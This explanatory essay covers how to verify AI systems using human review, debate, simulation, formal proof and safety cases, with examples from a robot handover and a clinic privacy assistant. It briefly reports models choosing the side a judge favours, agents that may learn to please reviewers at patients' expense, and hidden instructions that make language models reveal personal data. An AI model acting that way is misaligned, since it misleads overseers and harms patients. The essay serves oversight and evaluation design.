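A reviewer who can't judge a 40-page summary may still be able to check whether one dose in it matches the record. An AI system can divide a large judgement into small questions like this, suggest answers to some, leave the rest to a person and combine the results.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried this on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. Three of the 416 participants answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted. Splitting the questions raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions the assisting model got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

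Showing people three possible answers had a similar effect. On questions that the model behind this method got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Both methods also made people worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans. Unassisted people got 89.7% of these right, compared with 84.9% when the task was split and 81.2% when they saw possible answers. Shi and colleagues cannot show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

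One likely cause is that people had little left to do. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. This defeats the purpose of a human check, which is to catch the model's mistakes. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording the reviewer's own verdict before showing the model's suggestions.

Splitting a judgment into parts works better when each part is a separate fact that someone can look up. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing debt cases. The assistant dealt with each legal requirement, such as the date of the last payment, separately and cited the relevant documents. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they worked 24% to 34% faster.

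The parts also have to preserve the original question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people had to decide whether an assistant was being deceptive. The model split this into questions about the conversation's topic and left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, and the answer was wrong in every deception case. Splitting up a privacy check can fail in the same way. In Huang and colleagues' hotel example, each of the two requests could pass a separate check, although together they suggest diabetes.

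### Judgements without an answer key

Almost all of these experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could count how often people were wrong. But nobody has an answer key for whether a doctor treating a broken wrist should see a patient's psychiatric history. Jain and colleagues suggest that on questions of human preference, people are more accurate than AI by definition.

This is true of what people want, but their approval of a particular system can still depend on a factual mistake. Someone may accept the psychiatric summaries because they believe that only doctors read them, when receptionists do too. Critiques and checkable parts can correct that belief. The experiments therefore give some reason to use assistance for the factual parts of a value judgement, such as who can see a record and whether the treatment requires it. They provide much less evidence about how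 to weigh privacy against convenience once the facts are clear.

Kenton and colleagues doubt that their results will carry over easily to questions without an objective answer, where a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, provide some evidence for this concern. They recorded which side four models took on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They then described to each model a judge likely to hold the opposite view and let the model choose a side to defend. The models tended to switch to the side the judge would favour.

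The same study found that models won more often when they defended the side they had originally taken, which partly supports the idea that sincere arguments have an advantage. But in direct comparisons, another model rated the arguments for the opposite side as better. Models made all these judgements, so people might respond differently. And even if a model argues best for its original view, people might not endorse that view.

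The judgement of the person affected can partly substitute for an answer key. In one of Shi and colleagues' eight datasets, the task is to identify which of two replies the original participant in a conversation preferred. This works when only one person's wishes matter, but not when patients and receptionists want different things.

A hospital can also test whether a debate informs people or only persuades them. It could run each debate twice, with the more persuasive model switching sides the second time. If people side with that model both times, they are responding to its skill. If they reach the same verdict both times, the arguments may be informing them, although both debaters could still have left out the same important fact.

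### Signs that approval is misleading

The clearest warning is approval that falls when people can look more closely. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns reviewers to judge summaries from an old or a new version of its agent. Some have three minutes, and others have 20 minutes, the patient's full record and the log of files the agent opened:

| Version | Approval after three minutes | Approval after 20 minutes with the record and log | Change |
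|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
| New | 80% | 62% | −18 points |

The new version looks better when people judge it quickly but worse when they judge it carefully. The hospital needs the old version for comparison, because people with more time may find more to criticise in anything. It should also vary time and information separately to learn whether more time or more information helped people find the faults.

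The reasons reviewers give help to show whether approval fell because the quick reviewers made mistakes. If those who object mention a missing allergy, the quick reviewers probably overlooked it. If they say that the agent should never have opened a file, some may have a stricter view of privacy, and the hospital has found a disagreement that it needs to settle in another way.

Experts with plenty of time can also identify faulty summaries from each version, and the hospital can measure how many of them ordinary reviewers approve. It would need about 110 faulty summaries per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 30% to 48%, roughly the change that Wen and colleagues found in programming. The faults should be the agent's own, because errors that staff insert deliberately may be easier to spot than those that remain after training on approval.

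Some harm becomes visible only later. The hospital could ask patients to rate the agent on the day they use it and again a month later, when they know whether it passed on their symptoms correctly and who read their notes. If the first rating rises from one version to the next while the second falls, the agent may be learning to please people at their expense. The hospital should follow up a random sample of patients, because reviewers who see only the cases that went badly may blame the agent for decisions that were reasonable at the time.

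## Combining the three kinds of evidence

Proof, simulation and human feedback miss different errors, so a developer who checks one requirement with all three can compare the results. If the results disagree, there may be a mistake in a model, a test or the wording of the requirement. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to a robot that hands objects to people.

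### A robot that hands over a table leg

The robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body and helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg and pulls gently. Sensors detect whether the person is looking at the leg, pulling on it and touching it, and the robot should let go only if all three are true.

At least 95% of handovers had to succeed for use in a factory, while 60% was enough for a research laboratory. Webster and colleagues focused on the success rate because models can give the same yes-or-no result but different success rates.

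They began with model checking. They had no data on the sensors, so they guessed that each reading was right 95% of the time. The calculated success rate was almost exactly 100%, because the modelled robot could keep taking new readings for up to 100 seconds.

Next they ran the robot's real control code in a simulator, where only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The robot sometimes dropped the leg, a failure the formal model had left out. The program that scored the runs would also have missed these drops, because it began checking only after the sensors had reported that the person was ready. The researchers rewrote it to start checking when the robot grasped the leg. They then had the real robot grasp and carry an object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, so the fault was real but occurred less often than in the simulator.

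Finally, ten volunteers practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, then attempted ten handovers each. Of these 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot lost its grip in two of the failures, the pressure sensor missed a gentle pull in seven, and the tracking system lost the object in three.

The researchers used these results to correct the simulator. They entered more realistic physical values, made the simulated tracking system fail about as often as the real one, and let the simulated person pull more gently. In 500 new runs, 87.8% of handovers succeeded. In one run, the control software crashed because the motion planner didn't respond in time. This fault had not appeared in the trials with people.

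Correcting the formal model took several steps. Entering the measured sensor error rates left its result near 100%. Those rates described whole handovers, but the model applied them to single readings and let the robot try again. Limiting each sensor to one reading lowered the success rate to 90.0%. The researchers then added the 2% chance of losing grip and the 0.2% chance of a crash. The gaze sensor had never failed, so the final result is the chance that the pressure sensor, the tracking system, the grip and the software all work:

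0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

### How much the agreement proves

The three success rates were now 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%, which Webster and colleagues summarise as 87.9%, give or take 0.1 percentage points. That margin is far too narrow, because they had adjusted both models to match the failures in the same 100 trials, so the three figures are not independent measurements. The trials alone have a margin of about 6 points. If we count the ten volunteers as the sample instead of the 100 handovers, the plausible range is roughly 78% to 98%, so the robot might meet the 95% target.

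The agreement shows that the known faults are enough to explain the observed failure rate. A stronger test would be to predict the results of new trials with different people.

Webster and colleagues also checked seven other requirements but did not try to reconcile the results. One required the robot to hand over the leg when the person was ready. The robot failed to do so in 10 of 98 trials with people, but never in simulation. The simulator's scoring program counted a person as ready only if the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could not count as a failure. The researchers recognised that this version of the requirement needed correcting.

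Some tools could not test every requirement. The robot broke its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 real trials and 63 of 500 simulated ones, but the formal model did not include speed. Another rule limited the speed of the robot's hand when it was within 10 centimetres of a person. The simulated person never came that close, though the volunteers did.

The robot must also never let go when the person is not ready. Model checking found that this always held, and the simulator recorded 53 tests without a violation. But the formal model assumed that the sensors never wrongly report that a person is ready. The 53 simulated tests match the 53 runs in which a sensor made the opposite error, reporting that a ready person was not ready. In the trials with people, every volunteer was ready every time. So none of the three tools tested the dangerous case, in which the sensors wrongly report that someone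 is ready.

### Extending the method to self-driving cars

*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar approach for automated vehicles. It sets out a plan and reports no results.

They start from the British Highway Code, which tells drivers not to join a road until there is a large enough gap to do so safely. Their logic defines a safe gap as a free stretch of road at least as long as the car. They plan to use model checking to prove that the car's decision program follows such rules. For simulation, they convert the rules for a left turn into questions a program can answer from a recording, such as whether the car signalled in time and stayed behind a cyclist.

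Proofs usually cover one rule at a time, because proving several together takes much more work. Simulation can test all the rules at once and reveal conflicts between them. Testers can also use a proof's assumptions to choose what to simulate. For example, a gap barely longer than the car counts as safe under the safe-gap formula, so a tester could simulate a lorry approaching that gap at speed.

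Schwammberger and colleagues want to use "corroborate" in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, in which evidence supports a claim more strongly when it comes from a serious attempt to refute the claim. Tuning a simulator until it matches earlier trials does not meet that standard, but testing a proof at the limits of its assumptions could.

A rule violation in simulation can also come from the simulator. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports checking simulated cars against traffic rules at two types of junction. Some of the faults came from the cars' driving policies and others from the simulator.

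### A clinic assistant that must protect privacy

Imagine a clinic whose language-model assistant answers messages, books appointments and sends records to other doctors. The clinic has three pieces of evidence that the assistant protects privacy:

- A proof shows that the program that sends records never sends one without a consent flag, a mark in the file indicating that the patient agreed.
- In 3,000 simulated conversations, the assistant never leaked information, which the testers defined as naming a patient's illness to someone not entitled to know. By the rule of three, the true leak rate could still be about 0.1%.
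- The assistant passed on information about patients 400 times in those conversations. Each of 400 panel members judged one of these disclosures, and they found 88% acceptable, give or take 3 points.

The proof holds for any request the language model sends to the program, so a caller can't persuade the assistant to send an unflagged record through the program. The simulations cover the assistant's messages, and the panel's verdict shows that people accept most of what the assistant passes on.

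None of this evidence shows that the flags are correct. A receptionist might tick the wrong box, or a patient might withdraw consent without anyone updating the file. If the clinic sends 10,000 flagged records a year and one flag in 200 is wrong, 50 records go out without consent, even though the proof is correct. The simulations won't reveal the problem because the testers gave their invented patients correct flags.

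Consent is also different from privacy. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) covers English guidance on software that listens to consultations and drafts notes. The guidance does not require explicit consent to use these tools in a patient's own care, but it treats transparency as essential. A correct flag does not show that the patient understood who would read the record.

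The assistant can also reveal an illness without naming it. For example, if a patient's employer calls, the assistant might reply that the patient will be free after her appointment with the oncologist. Neither the proof nor the leak count covers this reply, because the assistant has sent no record and named no illness.

Even for leaks that fit the testers' definition, 3,000 clean conversations do not rule out a rate of 1,000 leaks per million conversations. Lowering that limit to ten per million would take about 300,000 clean conversations, and it would still apply only to conversations like the simulated ones. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) notes that one patient may mention "my morning pill for my nerves" where another gives the drug and dose. The simulated patients need to vary in the same way, and they need to include attackers,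 since NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that hidden instructions can make language models reveal personal data.

The panel rejected 48 disclosures in conversations where the testers had counted no leaks, so the clinic should find out why. It could show each of the 48 to several more people, in case the first person made a mistake. Suppose most of these people object to 30 of the disclosures, all of which reveal an illness by implication. If the clinic adds such cases to its definition of a leak, the measured rate rises from zero to 30 in 3,000, or 1%. That is ten times the earlier upper limit, although the assistant and the conversations are the same.

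### Why the failure rates do not multiply

If three checks each have a 5% chance of missing a serious violation, the chance that all three miss it is one in 8,000, but only if the misses are independent.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the difference with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, they do so 10% of the time, and the extra nine techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai also compared seven methods of making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and mostly concerns training methods, but the arithmetic also applies to checks.

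A faulty specification is an obvious way for checks to fail together. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the clinic's definition of a leak is wrong in a way that hides the violation from all three checks. The chance that all three miss it is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05³ ≈ 2.01%

This is about 160 times the figure from multiplication. Making each check five times as reliable would barely lower the remaining risk, because nearly all of it comes from the definition.

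Multiplication also assumes that each check could catch the violation on its own. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative evidence, where each item supports the whole claim, from complementary evidence, where each item covers only part of it. The clinic's evidence is mostly complementary, because the proof covers records and the simulations cover messages, and a failure in either violates privacy. If the chance of an undetected problem is 1% for records and 2% for messages, the chance of at least one undetected problem is up to 3%.

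Formal methods for combining evidence can contain the same mistake. The method in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) assumes that sources of evidence for one claim are independent, so it will overstate confidence in the claim if the sources share an error. Webster and colleagues suggest that if three tools estimate reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, a developer can at least claim 92%. But a shared error could make all three estimates too high.

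A developer can make shared errors less likely by having separate teams turn the same plain description of the value into a formula, a scoring rule and a question for the panel, though the teams may still share a misunderstanding. To measure how often the checks fail together, the developer can plant 100 known violations. If the three checks miss 40, 30 and 20 of them, and their failures are independent, all three should miss about two of the same violations. If all three miss 12, the checks share a weakness, and those 12 cases should help the developer identify it.

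### Matching the tool to the claim

The best tool depends on the kind of claim, and each leaves something for another check:

| Kind of claim | Example | Main tool | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program never does something | It never sends a record without a flag | Proof | Whether the flags are right |
| A failure is rare | Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains a leak | Simulation | Whether real conversations resemble the simulated ones |
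| The parts work together | The assistant still protects records when the booking system crashes | Simulation, then supervised trials | Faults too rare to appear in either |
| One version is no worse than another | An update leaks no more than the old version | Simulation of both versions on the same cases | Whether the old version was good enough |
| People accept the behaviour | Patients approve of what the assistant tells relatives | Human feedback | Whether they know the relevant facts, and who objects |
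| The specification captures the value | "Leak" covers everything patients would call one | Human feedback on cases from proofs and simulations | Cases that nobody thought of |

### Recording the argument in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three parts: a claim, which can be true or false; evidence, meaning facts such as test results; and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The same format suits other values, and *Fair by design* (2024) applies it to the fairness of systems that help doctors make decisions.

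A safety case for the clinic's assistant might begin like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Check again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records go out only with the patient's consent | Proof about the sending program | The flags are correct | The sending program or the record system changes |
| Messages rarely reveal private information | 3,000 simulated conversations | Real patients write like the simulated ones | The model, its instructions, its tools or its users change |
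| Patients accept what the assistant passes on | 400 panel judgements | The panel resembles the clinic's patients | The patients, the law or people's attitudes change |

Listing the assumptions makes the problem with the flags harder to overlook. The clinic can assign someone to test the assumption that the flags match patients' consent, for example by phoning 300 patients.

Companies already use safety cases to make decisions. The self-driving truck company Aurora launched a driverless service in 2025, and its *Guiding the Industry* explains that the company based the decision on a safety case. Aurora assigns each claim in the safety case to a team, which must produce the evidence for it. Another truck developer, Torc, requires an outside assessor to endorse its safety case before its trucks drive without a human.

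In an example from Lee, Zhu and colleagues, a government normally has two people score each bid for a contract, and a pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the main claim was that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 invented bids, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with GPT-4o and one person and 3.0% with two people, against an acceptable limit of 5%.

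Setting out the argument this way makes its weak points easier to find. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the two results differ by less than one bid. The paper says the 5% limit applies to the difference between the two processes, but then compares it with the 2.8% result. A limit of 5 points on the difference would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%. Consistency is also weak evidence of fairness, because a person and an AI system with the same bias would agree.

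A safety case can look convincing even if nobody responsible for the decision understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this is becoming more likely as companies work faster and use AI to write their documents. They propose testing decision-makers' understanding by asking them to explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. They have designed these tests but not yet tried them on decision-makers. They also want the safety case to list its simplifications and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision.

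Barrett and colleagues also point out that developers of the most advanced AI models do not supply safety cases that customers could build into their own. A clinic therefore has to treat the model as a component it knows little about and rely on controls around it, such as the program that checks the flags.

### When a change requires a new check

The last column of the clinic's safety case shows which checks to repeat after a change. If the supplier updates the language model, the proof still holds because it covers any request the model might send, but the clinic has to run the simulations again. If the clinic starts treating teenagers, it needs new simulated patients and new panel members, and perhaps a new rule about what parents may see. A new tool that can email documents needs its own proof, because it adds another way for records to get out.

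Some changes happen without the clinic's knowledge. Lee, Zhu and colleagues note that suppliers may update a model outside the control of the organisation that uses it. The clinic should record the exact version it tested and, if possible, require notice of updates in its contract. NHS England also warns that products built on language models may gain new functions unintentionally or through a user's instructions. For example, a tool that was checked only for summarising consultations might start suggesting diagnoses.

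Lee, Zhu and colleagues recommend showing that an updated version is not significantly worse than the one before it. This check can miss a series of small declines. Suppose the leak rate starts at 1% and each update raises it by 0.3 percentage points. With 3,000 simulated conversations per version, the clinic would miss the first rise about four times in five. After five updates, the rate would be 2.5%. The clinic should also compare each version with the original and with a fixed limit.

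People's values may change even if the system does not. Tzeng and Dignum criticise research that treats privacy as a fixed set of preferences. Every year, the clinic could show some of the old disclosures to a new panel. If approval of them falls from 88% to 75%, and the clinic recruited both panels in the same way, attitudes have probably changed. The clinic would then have to revise its definition of a leak and score the simulations again.

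Official standards change too. NHS England published the first version of its guidance in April 2025 and the third in July 2026. A safety case should record which version the clinic followed.

### What monitoring adds

A supervised trial can come between simulation and ordinary use. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes 100 conversations between patients and an AI system called AMIE, each watched live by a doctor. The trial excluded pregnant patients, emergencies and people whose main complaint was their mental health. Patients also knew that someone was watching, which probably made them less likely to challenge the system. Even if a trial of this size revealed no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

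Monitoring after launch covers the clinic's real patients, flags and requests. Staff who review 200 randomly chosen conversations a week will read 10,400 in a year. If they find no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate would fall to about 0.03%, assuming that they recognise every leak and the assistant does not change.

Complaints alone are a poor substitute for reviewing conversations, because patients often don't know who has seen their information. If reviewers find one leak per 1,000 conversations but patients complain about one per 50,000, patients are reporting only 2% of the leaks. Some harms don't appear in the conversations. NHS England advises watching for groups of patients who hesitate to seek care because they object to the technology. It also tells organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

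Neither the proof nor the simulated conversations would reveal a leak from a supplier's servers, which NHS England lists among the risks. To check for one, the clinic would have to ask for the supplier's access logs or arrange an independent security audit.

Reviewing conversations also intrudes on patients' privacy, since staff read messages that patients meant for someone else. The clinic can limit this intrusion by removing names, restricting who may review the sample and telling patients about the review. It should also decide before launch how many confirmed leaks would make it suspend the assistant, because agreeing on a number will be harder once staff depend on the assistant every day.
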